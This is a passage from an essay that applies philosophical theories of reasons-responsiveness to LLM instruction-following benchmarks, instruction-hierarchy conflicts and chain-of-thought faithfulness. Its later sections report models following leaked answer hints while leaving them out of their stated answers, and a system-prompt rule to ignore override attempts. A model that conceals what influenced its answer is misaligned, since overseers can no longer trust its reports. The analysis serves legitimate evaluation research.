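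On this account, reactivity is like a car's brakes. A driver may notice a lorry and overlook a cyclist, but if her brakes worked for the lorry, they would have worked for the cyclist too. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza infer that if the weak drinker would have put down her glass when a police officer walked in, she was able to put it down for the reason she actually had.

Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so extreme that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man misses a family wedding that he knows he has good reason to attend. He recognises reasons in a sensible pattern, and he would react to one of them by fleeing a fire. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (Waller 2014), Mele concludes that the theory makes this man morally responsible for staying at home. That seems harsh, because the fact that he would leave in a fire does not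 show that he could leave for an ordinary reason such as a wedding.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the agoraphobic man's terror sets off a different mechanism, one that plays no part when he stays at home. His escape would then not be evidence about the mechanism that kept him from the wedding. According to Heering (2023), in *Reasons-responsiveness, modality and rational blind spots*, they say something similar about a drug user who suddenly manages to resist because he has "more energy and focus": he is then acting from a different mechanism.

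This reply preserves the verdict but weakens the general claim. If any reaction to an extreme reason may come from a new mechanism, no example could show that reactivity is not all of a piece. It is also unclear why the drinker's reaction to the police officer should count against her, since the officer's arrival might have given her more energy and focus too. Fischer and Ravizza need an independent way to tell when the mechanism has changed.

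Waller changes the condition instead, by distinguishing weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones. This kind of distinction allows that a person who reacts to a fire might still be unable to react to an ordinary good reason, however clearly he sees it. McKenna, who had made a similar criticism, suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could strengthen reactivity enough to exclude such cases and still leave it weaker than receptivity. He credits Mele with observing that it would be hard to say how much weaker. Fischer came to think that the theory does not need the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, but without that claim something else has to explain why a single reaction should be enough.

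In a 2013 paper, McKenna went further and developed a theory in which the agent, rather than a mechanism inside the agent, responds to reasons. This fits ordinary speech, since we say that Jones saw a reason and acted on it. But such a theory has to explain how Jones can respond to reasons while Black stands ready to make him shoot regardless. One option is to say that Black masks Jones's responsiveness.

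### Reasons that a responsive person cannot see

Receptivity causes a different problem, because Fischer and Ravizza allow it to have gaps. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and in at least some situations he would refrain for that reason. But he is inexplicably unable to see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. The reasons he recognises can still form the required pattern despite one gap, so Tony seems to count as moderately responsive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

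Fischer and Ravizza might reply that such a peculiar pattern isn't understandable after all. But then Tony would also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, since the same mechanism would be at work, even though he knows perfectly well that her pain matters. Saying that receptivity is also all of a piece is unattractive too, because people do seem to be blind to some reasons. Todd and Tognazzini are more sympathetic to the idea that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others, so that nobody could be blind to your pain alone. However, they can change the example so that Tony is blind to pain in general but alert to every other kind of reason. Their own solution is to add the condition that there must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the person recognises it.

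Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, calls such gaps rational blind spots and argues that they affect action as well as recognition. In one example, Milena sees sufficient reason not to insult David when he annoys her, and she would act on the same reason with anyone else, but with him she cannot stop herself. In another, Katharina insults people because of an old trauma, even when she knows she shouldn't. The exception is David, with whom she has a mysterious bond. One day, when he is being very annoying, she weighs the reasons and holds her tongue. Heering judges that Katharina is in control at that moment and that Milena, when she shouts at David, is not. But Milena responds properly in nearly all similar situations and Katharina in hardly any, so a test based on similar situations gives the wrong result for both.

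A defender of such tests might set Katharina's trauma aside, as Fischer and Ravizza set Black aside. To be consistent, she would also have to set aside whatever makes Milena lose her temper with David, and then Milena would count as being in control. Heering compares this to telling someone who is drowning because of a cramp that she can still swim, since she would swim if she had no cramp. The defender might instead describe the capacity more narrowly and say that Milena lacks the capacity to respond to reasons not to insult David. Heering answers that a blind spot can be narrower than any sensible description of a capacity. If the defender keeps adding details to match it, she will be left with only the actual situation and nothing to compare it to. He concludes that whether someone responded to a reason depends on what explains her action.

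The objection is serious for a theory of control over single actions. It is less serious for an account of competence, because competence is a standing ability and Heering accepts that Milena keeps a capacity to respond in some general sense. An evaluator can truthfully report that a model follows length limits, and add that it fails to do so when the question is about tax. But she would be wrong to infer from the model's general record that a tax answer of the right length was a response to the limit.

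### What to hold fixed in a model

All of these verdicts depend on what counts as the same mechanism, and nobody has a settled rule for that. According to Heering's 2023 article, Fischer has argued that the theory does not need clear criteria. McKenna has sketched a standard based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions. Carolina Sartorio appeals to the actual causes of an action instead of mechanisms, and on her view those causes include absences. For example, part of the reason Jones fired may be that no child ran into the room.

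An evaluator cannot leave the matter open in the same way, because she has to decide what to keep fixed across tests. If she takes the mechanism to be the model's weights, she can change anything in the input, including the system instruction, and her results describe the model wherever someone uses it. This approach comes closest to the test based on Smith's account.

She might instead take the mechanism to be the weights together with a particular prompt, and this choice can change the verdict on an answer. Suppose the system instruction is "Always answer in three sentences, whatever the user asks for," and a user who asks for five gets three. If the system instruction is part of the mechanism, the mechanism is unresponsive to users' limits, because it would produce three sentences whatever limit the user set. If the mechanism is the weights alone, the system instruction is one of the reasons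 the model has to take into account, and three sentences may well be the right response to it.

A third candidate for the mechanism is the whole agent, including its tools, its stored notes and the software that calls the model repeatedly. Such an agent might use a small program to count the sentences in each draft, and rewrite the draft until the number was right. It could then meet nearly every limit even if the weights alone would miss half of them. The counting program is part of the mechanism because it helps produce the answer. The checking program in the earlier example was not part of the mechanism because it stayed idle, just as Black played no part in making Jones shoot.

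A sensible rule is to hold fixed whatever will stay fixed in use. A developer choosing a model to build on needs to know about the weights, since she will write her own system instruction. A customer who buys the finished agent needs to know how it behaves with the tools and system instruction it comes with, so a verdict on the weights alone is of no use to her.

The rule still does not identify which process inside the network produced a given answer. Outputs alone may not be enough to identify it, as with Smith's common-structure condition.

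### Does a competent model need to own its mechanism?

The ownership condition helps Fischer and Ravizza address manipulation. If someone implanted in a person a process that responds to reasons very well, it would still seem wrong to hold her responsible for the first thing it made her do. She would lack guidance control because she had not taken responsibility for that process.

Unlike responsibility on Fischer and Ravizza's account, competence does not depend on how a person acquired an ability or how she regards it. If a hypnotist gave a woman the ability to read music overnight, without her knowledge, she could read a score the next morning, even though she would not yet have taken responsibility for whatever now happened when she looked at one.

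Developers could likewise train a model to write that it is an agent whose choices have effects and that people may fairly resent what it does, or to write the opposite. Neither statement would by itself change how well the model keeps to length limits. It is also doubtful that writing the first statement would amount to taking responsibility, since Fischer and Ravizza require the person to hold this view of herself and to base it on evidence. Anyone who wanted to blame a model would have to settle that question, but an evaluator of instruction-following can leave ownership out.

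She should be more hesitant to drop the requirement that some of the reasons be moral. Competence requires receptivity to the reasons that can outweigh an instruction, and some of these are moral. A model can count sentences without recognising any moral reasons, but in the example of the two medicines, a model that could not recognise danger to the user as a reason would keep to the limit and leave out the warning.

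### A hundred prompts

In an invented example, a model writes five sentences unless the prompt calls for a particular length. An evaluator writes 100 prompts that each require a length other than five sentences. In some, the user states a limit, and in others, the user mentions a fact that determines the length, such as how many sentences fit on a screen. Each prompt therefore gives the model sufficient reason to depart from its default.

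She uses each of 100 prompts in two fresh conversations, asking the model only how long the answer should be in one and asking for the answer itself in the other. The model states the length requirement correctly for 92 prompts, and for 55 of those it also writes an answer of the right length. So it recognises 92 per cent of the requirements and acts on about 60 per cent of those.

Whether the model is regularly receptive depends on the eight prompts it got wrong. If all eight put the limit in a footnote, the pattern makes sense. If the model recognises limits of six and eight sentences but not seven, in the same wording, the pattern is as puzzling as that of the buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. The evaluator acts as the interviewer here, and she can check the pattern against the prompts without relying on the model's explanations.

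The figure of 92 also needs some care, because the model stated each requirement in one conversation and wrote its answer in another, and the processes may have been different. A correct statement shows that the weights can produce the right description of the task, but not that the process that wrote the five-sentence answer used the limit. Asking both questions in one conversation would not solve the problem, because the model's statement would be part of the input for its answer and might improve the result. Experimenters who measure the gap between a real model's judgements and its actions face this problem.

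Weak reactivity is easier to establish. If the pattern of recognition is acceptable and includes some moral reasons, one answer of the right length is enough, as long as the model wrote it because of the requirement. The table compares the model with three others that recognise the same 92 requirements but act on different numbers of them.

| Recognised, out of 100 | Acted on | Strongly responsive | Moderately responsive | Recognised and acted on |
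|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 92 | No | Yes | 92% |
| 92 | 55 | No | Yes | 55% |
| 92 | 1 | No | Yes | 1% |
| 92 | 0 | No | Not shown | 0% |

Weak reactivity requires only one possible success, so the model that acts on a single requirement gets the same verdict as the one that acts on all 92. Even the model that acts on none might pass, because the evaluator has not tried every possible prompt. The best of the four models fails the strong standard because it does not recognise eight of the requirements.

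Fischer and Ravizza's standard is reasonably low, since it is a standard for responsibility and people are responsible for many failures to do what they know they should. If a man keeps one promise out of 92, and the one he keeps shows that he could have kept the others, he is to blame for breaking 91, but nobody should rely on him. Because the standard has to include people who often fail, meeting it doesn't show how likely a model is to follow an instruction, which is what a user wants to know.

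A rate of 55 per cent is poor for that purpose. If a task contains five requirements and the model has an independent 55 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all five about one time in twenty. A company that uses the model to write text for a small screen might need 99 successes in 100, so a moderately responsive model could still be useless to it.

Vincent (2013), in *Blame, desert and compatibilist capacity*, argues that the standard is unsatisfactory even for responsibility, because a capacity in Fischer and Ravizza's sense cannot justify blame or retributive punishment. They judge a mechanism by how it would behave, at a given moment, in other possible situations. Vincent proposes to judge it instead by whether it responds to reasons often enough in the actual world over a span of time. This would distinguish the model that acts on 55 requirements from the one that acts on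 a single requirement, although someone would still have to decide what counts as often enough.

The difference between possible situations and the actual record is less clear for a model than for a person, because the evaluator's 100 prompts are already a record of what the model did. But she chose those prompts, so a log of a month's real use would give a better idea of how often the model responds to the instructions it normally receives. If nobody asked about a dangerous combination of medicines that month, though, the log would contain no evidence about whether the model would give the warning, and it would combine the behavior of two different models if the developers replaced the weights halfway through.

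Repeated runs can also test whether reactivity is all of a piece in this model. On 37 prompts, the model stated the requirement correctly but wrote an answer of the wrong length. The evaluator could run each of these prompts fifty times. If the model often got the length right on each of them, its failures would resemble those of the weak drinker, who was able to act on the reason she recognised. But suppose twelve of the 37 prompts are medical, and the model never gets the length right on any of them, although it always states the limit correctly. The model would then resemble Milena, and its 55 successes elsewhere would be no evidence that it can keep to a limit in a medical answer.

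## Experiments that change the instruction

Researchers have run tests like these on real models since 2023. They keep the weights fixed, change the instruction in the prompt, and count the right answers. The changes they make determine what they can infer about competence from the count.

An experiment of this kind needs both relevant and irrelevant variations. A model with a fixed habit, like the one that always wrote three sentences, passes any test that uses only irrelevant variations. Relevant variations alone are not enough either. Suppose an evaluator alternates between asking for capitals and asking for lower case, and checks only that the output changes each time. A model that switches style whenever anything in the prompt changes will pass, and she won't notice the flaw until she changes something irrelevant, such as a comma. She can make the test stricter by requiring the correct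 style, but a model that obeys only one exact wording of each request would still pass, so she needs to reword the requests as well.

### Rewording the request

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, which later researchers have used as a standard test. It consists of about 500 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". They chose such instructions to avoid relying on human raters, who are slow and expensive, or judge models, which may be biased. They reported results for two models. The prompts cover 25 types of instruction, but each prompt appears in only one wording, so a pass could depend on that wording.

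Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. These changes were irrelevant to the task, yet the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models and after instruction tuning. A format that suited one model did not reliably suit another, so comparing models on a single format could be misleading.

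Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, extended IFEval with both kinds of variation. They used a language model to write nine "cousins" of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a compatible requirement, and three change the original requirement slightly or, if it has no adjustable part, attach it to a different task. A program checks the answers, and a model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all nine cousins.

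Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 was the most reliable, passing 95.9 per cent of the original prompts but only 78.4 per cent of the groups. The best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 92.1 to 71.0 per cent, and the very small Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0 to 22.2 per cent. Rewording lowered pass rates the least. When groups contained only the original and one kind of cousin, GPT-5 passed 90.4 per cent of those with rewordings, 88.7 per cent of those with changed requirements or tasks, and 86.5 per cent of those with added requirements.

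These drops are less dramatic than they look, because a model with an independent 95.9 per cent chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only about 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so if the cousins are about as hard as the originals, its failures are probably concentrated in certain groups of prompts.

Some of the relevant variations are also weaker tests than they seem. In Dong and colleagues' example, a request for at least 400 words becomes a request for around 450. A model that always wrote 450 words would pass both. A relevant variation can expose a fixed habit only if no single answer satisfies both prompts.

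Their pilot experiment is better in this respect. They took 48 prompts and varied the requested length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, asking for at least, at most or around that many words, which made 10,944 prompts. No fixed length could satisfy them all. The model, Qwen3-8B, was so sensitive to the number that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, even though any answer that fits the first limit also fits the second.

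The group scores do not distinguish a model that lacks a capacity from one that has it but fails to exercise it, because a model that passes nine of the ten prompts gets the same score as a model that passes none. Resampling helps with this. Dong and colleagues drew several answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any of them was right. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. This suggests that, like Smith's Blanking John, the smaller model could often easily have given the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

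This way of scoring is generous. If each answer has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, a model would pass a group of ten prompts about 11 per cent of the time with one answer per prompt, but about 92 per cent of the time with three. A separate program also has to pick out the right answer, which the model itself might not be able to do. The gains levelled off at around twelve answers per prompt. The groups that a model still fails with twelve are the most likely to reflect a missing capacity, although a slightly different prompt might bring out the right answer.

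### When the scoring causes the difference

A right answer can count as wrong because the evaluator's program does not recognise it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier researchers reported. Some evaluators look for an answer in one exact form. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, without looking at its written answer. Both methods can give different results when the prompt's format changes, even if the model's written answer would be equally good.

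Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. They compared older scoring methods with a judge model that checked whether an answer had the right meaning. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the older scoring and 0.005 under the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

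Average accuracy can stay the same while the model gets different questions wrong. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions, and the verdict was the same for all twelve templates on 43 of them (86 per cent). Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73 per cent. These differences between templates matter to someone testing whether a capacity is stable across rewordings, though an evaluator who only wants to rank models can ignore them.

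The objection is strongest where the format of the answer doesn't matter, as in a science question. It applies much less to Dong and colleagues' results, because a program that counts words does not mark a synonym as an error. When the user asked for a particular format, a lenient judge can instead count failures as successes. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments in which Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions at a time. With ten instructions, the rate of full success was 0.657 when scored by a judge model but 0.213 when scored by a program.

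### Changing the rule

Another design changes the rules of a task that the model already does well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven such tasks. In one, the model adds two-digit numbers in base 9, where 8 is followed by 10, so 25 + 37 is 63 instead of 62. In another, it works with programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. In a third, the model judges whether chess openings are legal when the knights and bishops have swapped starting places.

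Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 under the usual and the changed rules. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed rules, but they consistently did substantially worse than under the usual ones.

A model might fail because it ignored the new rule or because it couldn't apply it, so Wu and colleagues added easier questions to check whether the model had understood the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, because in base 9 the number after 18 is 20, not 19. The check resembles a test of receptivity, and the main task resembles a test of reactivity. For most tasks, however, the model answers the two in separate prompts, so the drawback in the example of the hundred prompts applies here too.

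The check also doesn't show why a model that understands the rule fails to apply it. Adding in base 9 is hard for most people too, because they have had little practice. A model that answers 62 has given the base-ten answer, which suggests that it added in base ten out of habit. A model that answers 64 was probably trying to add in base 9 and made a mistake. Neither error shows whether the model lacks the capacity or has it but didn't exercise it. To find out, an evaluator would have to test whether the model succeeds in base 9 under other conditions, for instance after a worked example.

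*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a later study, reports that altering problems lowered the accuracy of two small models trained with reinforcement learning, from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the one with seven billion parameters and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the one with three billion. One altered problem put addition before multiplication, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20. The model calculated in the usual order anyway, which suggests a habit. However, the paper's conclusion that models "consistently default" to memorised knowledge is too strong, because the larger model still got about two in five of the altered problems right. These models are too small, and those of Wu and colleagues too old, to tell us much about the models released in 2026.

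The basic design supplies only relevant variations, so an evaluator who also wants irrelevant ones has to reword the changed rule. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a test of a small model that includes both kinds. The test used reworded versions of rules the model had never seen, and pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether an exception applied, so that each situation required a different action. After training on such pairs, the model got both situations right in 98.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 30 per cent for the baseline.

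They still decline to call this rule-following, because the pairs change the facts but not the rule. The model might have learned that an exception usually reverses the decision, without using the rule it was given. The decisive test would change only the rule and keep the facts the same, and they had not yet run it. Relevant variations in general call for similar caution, because when the right answer changes, the model's output may change with it for a reason unrelated to the instruction.

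### Many instructions at once

A model that can follow any one of a hundred instructions may not be able to follow all of them together. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, in which twenty models had to write business reports that included between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, even the best model included only 68 per cent of them.

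The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before answering, followed instructions almost perfectly up to a certain number and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, the models were noticeably more likely to miss those near the end of the list, although the order of the list doesn't change what the model should do.

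Each new list of words is a relevant variation, since a generic report would contain few of the listed words. Apart from these effects of position, the design provides little evidence about irrelevant variations. An evaluator could add some by shuffling the list or rewording the request.

To interpret a failure under load, we need to know how well the model follows each instruction alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's performance on single instructions of fifteen types. The model always succeeded in adding a title and in avoiding commas, but it produced the right number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time. Its average across the fifteen types was about 90 per cent. Even if instructions did not interfere with one another, a model with a 90 per cent chance of following each would follow ten together only about 35 per cent of the time. A fall in the number of perfect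 answers therefore does not by itself show that the load made any single instruction harder to follow. Jaroslawicz and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each instruction separately.

The design can show that a model has the capacity to follow each instruction but fails to follow them all. It doesn't show whether the model lacks a further capacity to handle the whole set, or has that capacity and fails to exercise it. Making the instructions easier to find is one way to test this. In an experiment that Kutomanov summarises, models had to follow up to six formatting requirements throughout a twenty-turn conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share the models met by 22.3 percentage points on average. Evidently the models had the capacity to meet many of the requirements they had been missing, but failed to exercise it when the requirements were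 scattered through the conversation. It is unclear whether such a simple change would help with 500 words.

Kutomanov's own experiment measures the limit more precisely. The instructions are rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so they are all equally simple and a program can check every replacement. He sent GPT-4o mini 2,958 requests, with 642,430 replacements to check, and estimates that the model can follow 37 or 38 rules at a success rate of 95 per cent. The number drops to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needs replacing. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so these figures are not a guide to newer models. But reporting a number of rules at a stated success rate is better than asking whether a model can follow many instructions, because it makes the choice of threshold explicit.

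### Instructions of different authority

When two instructions conflict, a competent model should follow the one with more authority. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested this with 100 writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in English versus French, or writing at least ten sentences versus fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system message, which should take precedence, and the other in the user's message, then swapped the two, for a total of 1,200 prompts. A program checked which requirement each answer met.

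The swap is a relevant variation that leaves the wording of both requirements unchanged. It is necessary because the models favoured some requirements even when nothing indicated a priority. All six, for example, favoured lower case over capitals, so they could appear to follow the system message whenever it asked for lower case. Geng and colleagues also tested both kinds of variation by writing longer versions of the prompts that kept the same conflicts, which is an irrelevant change.

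The table gives their results for the short prompts, as percentages. The second column gives the success rate with a single requirement. The third and fourth columns give the share of answers that met only the requirement with priority. In the third, the only sign of priority was the requirement's place in the system message. In the fourth, the prompt labelled the requirements and the user's message stated which had priority.

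| Model | One requirement | Priority from system message | Labels and stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

A model that always met one of the two requirements, regardless of which message contained it, would score 50 in the third column. All six models scored lower, so they must have met the user's requirement more often than the other, or often met neither. Inability to meet the requirements cannot explain the low scores, because the models did well when given one at a time.

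The last column shows that the models also had some capacity to put one requirement first, but most of them failed to treat the system message as having priority. They may have been like a new employee who ignores the manager's instructions because nobody has said who the manager is. The experiment therefore separates the capacity to follow a stated priority, which the models had to varying degrees, from the capacity to recognise an unstated one. It does not settle whether the models that failed lacked the capacity to recognise an unstated priority or had it and didn't exercise it.

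Newer models do much better at this. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations five times on each of 2,688 scenarios. When the user's request conflicted with the system instruction, the models followed the system instruction 84.6 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1. The average was lower, at 69.6 per cent, when the user's request conflicted with text returned by a tool, though Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors in those scenarios.

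A model that refuses too readily could still score well on a test made up only of conflicts. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe this in *IH-Challenge* as a shortcut that models can learn in training. They also warn that a model may seem to get the priority wrong when it has simply failed to follow an instruction. McCauley and colleagues' 365 scenarios without a conflict help with both problems. The models passed 96.6 per cent of these in the system-and-user part of the test, so conflict explains most of the fall to 84.6 per cent.

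In many of the remaining failures, the model seems to have the capacity to comply but not to exercise it. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain version of the system instruction with a firmer one that told the model to ignore attempts to override it. On the same set of conflicts, the firmer version raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent, and raised Qwen 3 235B's from 33.1 to 70.6 per cent. The plain instruction already had priority, so the firmer wording should have changed little about what the model ought to do.

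More levels of authority make the problem harder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, attached priority numbers to instructions in 853 coding and instruction-following tasks, with up to twelve levels in one prompt. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the best scores on these tasks as 42.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. On tests with two levels, GPT-5.4 reportedly scores over 99 per cent.

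Part of this gap comes from strict scoring. A coding answer passes only if the program works and follows every winning style instruction, an average of six per task. A model that got each of the six right 86 per cent of the time would pass only about 40 per cent of the tasks, even if all its programs worked. But when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of levels and kept the rest of the task equally hard, performance still fell, so ranking the instructions must be part of the difficulty.

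Their design includes both kinds of variation. They assign the priorities at random, which changes which instruction should win, and they also vary how the prompt expresses the priorities while keeping their order fixed. The second change is irrelevant to which instruction should win, but it lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 per cent. The models were sensitive even to which numbers expressed the same order. The overall scores don't show whether a model lacks the capacity to rank instructions or has it and fails to use it, but a model that succeeds with one format and fails with another has at least some of that capacity.

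*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user's, and some were unaffected by which message an instruction was in. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but altering its internal activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent on four of the conflicts between the two messages.

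In most of these experiments, the system message has more authority than the user's message and also comes before it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping the text of each instruction the same and changing only where it appeared, which kind of message carried it, and what label it had. They tested 14 open models on 1,080 scenarios and used a program to score nearly 1.9 million replies. In one scenario, five instructions each require a different capitalisation style for the same field names.

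The order of conflicting lines had a large effect. When both were in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23 to 63 per cent did. Order is sometimes relevant, since a user who sends a second, different request has probably changed her mind. But this hardly justifies favouring the first line within a message, nor does it justify following a user's later line over the operator's policy, as every Qwen model did in most conflicts when the policy came first. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, usually followed the policy.

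The type of message also mattered, but often in the wrong direction. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy over a competing instruction less often when the policy came first in a real system or developer message than when the same text came first in a labeled user message. The differences ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

Some of the same models did well when the prompt stated the priorities. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B followed the operator's policy in only about 12 per cent of conflicts when the policy came first, but it followed numbered priorities about 91 per cent of the time. Like Geng and colleagues' models, these models seem to have more trouble recognising that the system message has authority than acting on a stated priority.

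The models' own comments are little help in checking this, because they rarely mention a conflict. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9 per cent of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12 per cent of its answers, and followed only the lower-priority requirement in less than 1 per cent of those. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned it in 16 per cent of its answers, but followed only the lower-priority requirement in half of those. Llama had detected that the requirements were incompatible, but this does not show that it had identified which one should take priority.

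## Experiments that change the evidence or the stated goal

An instruction can stay the same while the reasons for acting on it change. Suppose a student asks a model for the right answer to a chemistry question and adds that her professor favours option B. She still wants the right answer, but the model now has more evidence about which one it is. Or suppose a manager tells an agent to get a meeting room for Friday, but a colleague has already booked one, so the agent has no reason to book another. In both cases, the wording of the instruction does not determine what to do, so they test whether a model responds to reasons that nobody has stated as commands.

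### Planted hints

Experimenters often change the evidence by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. They then check whether the hint changed the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

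A model that changes its answer because of a worthless hint has responded to something that isn't a reason. If a good hint changes the answer but the model's stated reasoning leaves it out, the model may have responded to a reason without citing it. People do this too, as when someone recognises a friend's voice on the phone but can't say how.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions, using a judge model to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,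 and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

All the hints pointed to wrong answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked more closely at the 10,506 answers that matched them. The table's second column gives the share of answers that matched each hint, out of 5,976 per hint (twelve models answering 498 questions). The third column gives the share of those matches where words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user.

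| Hint | Answers that matched it (%) | Mentioned only in the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or unauthorised information | 54 | 62.7 |
| Information about the grader | 48 | 56.2 |
| A professor's opinion | 34 | 38.7 |
| Metadata | 26 | 55.4 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 11 | 72.2 |
| A visual pattern | 3 | 40.9 |

The model might have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, so a match does not prove that the hint changed the answer. But the visual pattern produced matches only 3 per cent of the time, so coincidence probably explains few of the other matches.

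The second column shows that the models were influenced more by a leaked answer, which is good evidence about which option is correct, than by a visual pattern, which is poor evidence. This is roughly how a model receptive to evidence would behave, since the models could not tell from the hint alone that the leaked answer was false. Using the leak is wrong because the model has no permission to do so, but the lack of permission casts no doubt on the answer. A model that followed the leak may therefore have responded well to the evidence but badly to the rule against using it.

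For the same reason, a planted hint is rarely a clear case of irrelevant information. Even a pattern in the answer options might reveal something about the answer key. Changing the student's name would be a better way to introduce an irrelevant variation. To vary the evidence, an experimenter could state how reliable the hint is. A responsive model should follow a professor said to be right 95 per cent of the time more often than one said to be right 30 per cent of the time.

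### Whether the model reports the hint

Of all the matching answers, 32.4 per cent mentioned the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer, 55.4 per cent only in the reasoning, and 11.8 per cent in neither. The extreme case is GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but in none of its 819 final answers.

Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognise the influence and "systematically suppress" it, but the counts don't establish this. A final answer that consists of one letter and a short explanation will leave out the hint even if the model isn't hiding anything. The counts also rely on keywords, some of which are ordinary words. "Source" counts as a mention of the metadata and "sequence" as a mention of the visual pattern, although either could easily appear in a science answer for other reasons. Keyword matching also misses paraphrases.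 Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Mentioning a hint is also weaker than admitting its influence. A model can write that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then answer B. This may happen most with the professor hint. The reasoning mentioned the professor in about 97 per cent of the matching cases, but the judge model classified it as acknowledging the hint's influence in only 53.9 per cent. Young warns that the two methods may measure different things, and for this hint the automatic classifiers agreed with one another barely more often than expected by chance.

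Models can leave good reasons as well as bad ones out of their reports. Young summarises an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles with planted hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If this result is right, a model's failure to mention a hint is not evidence that the hint was a bad reason, and a model's reports are a poor guide to the reasons it responds to.

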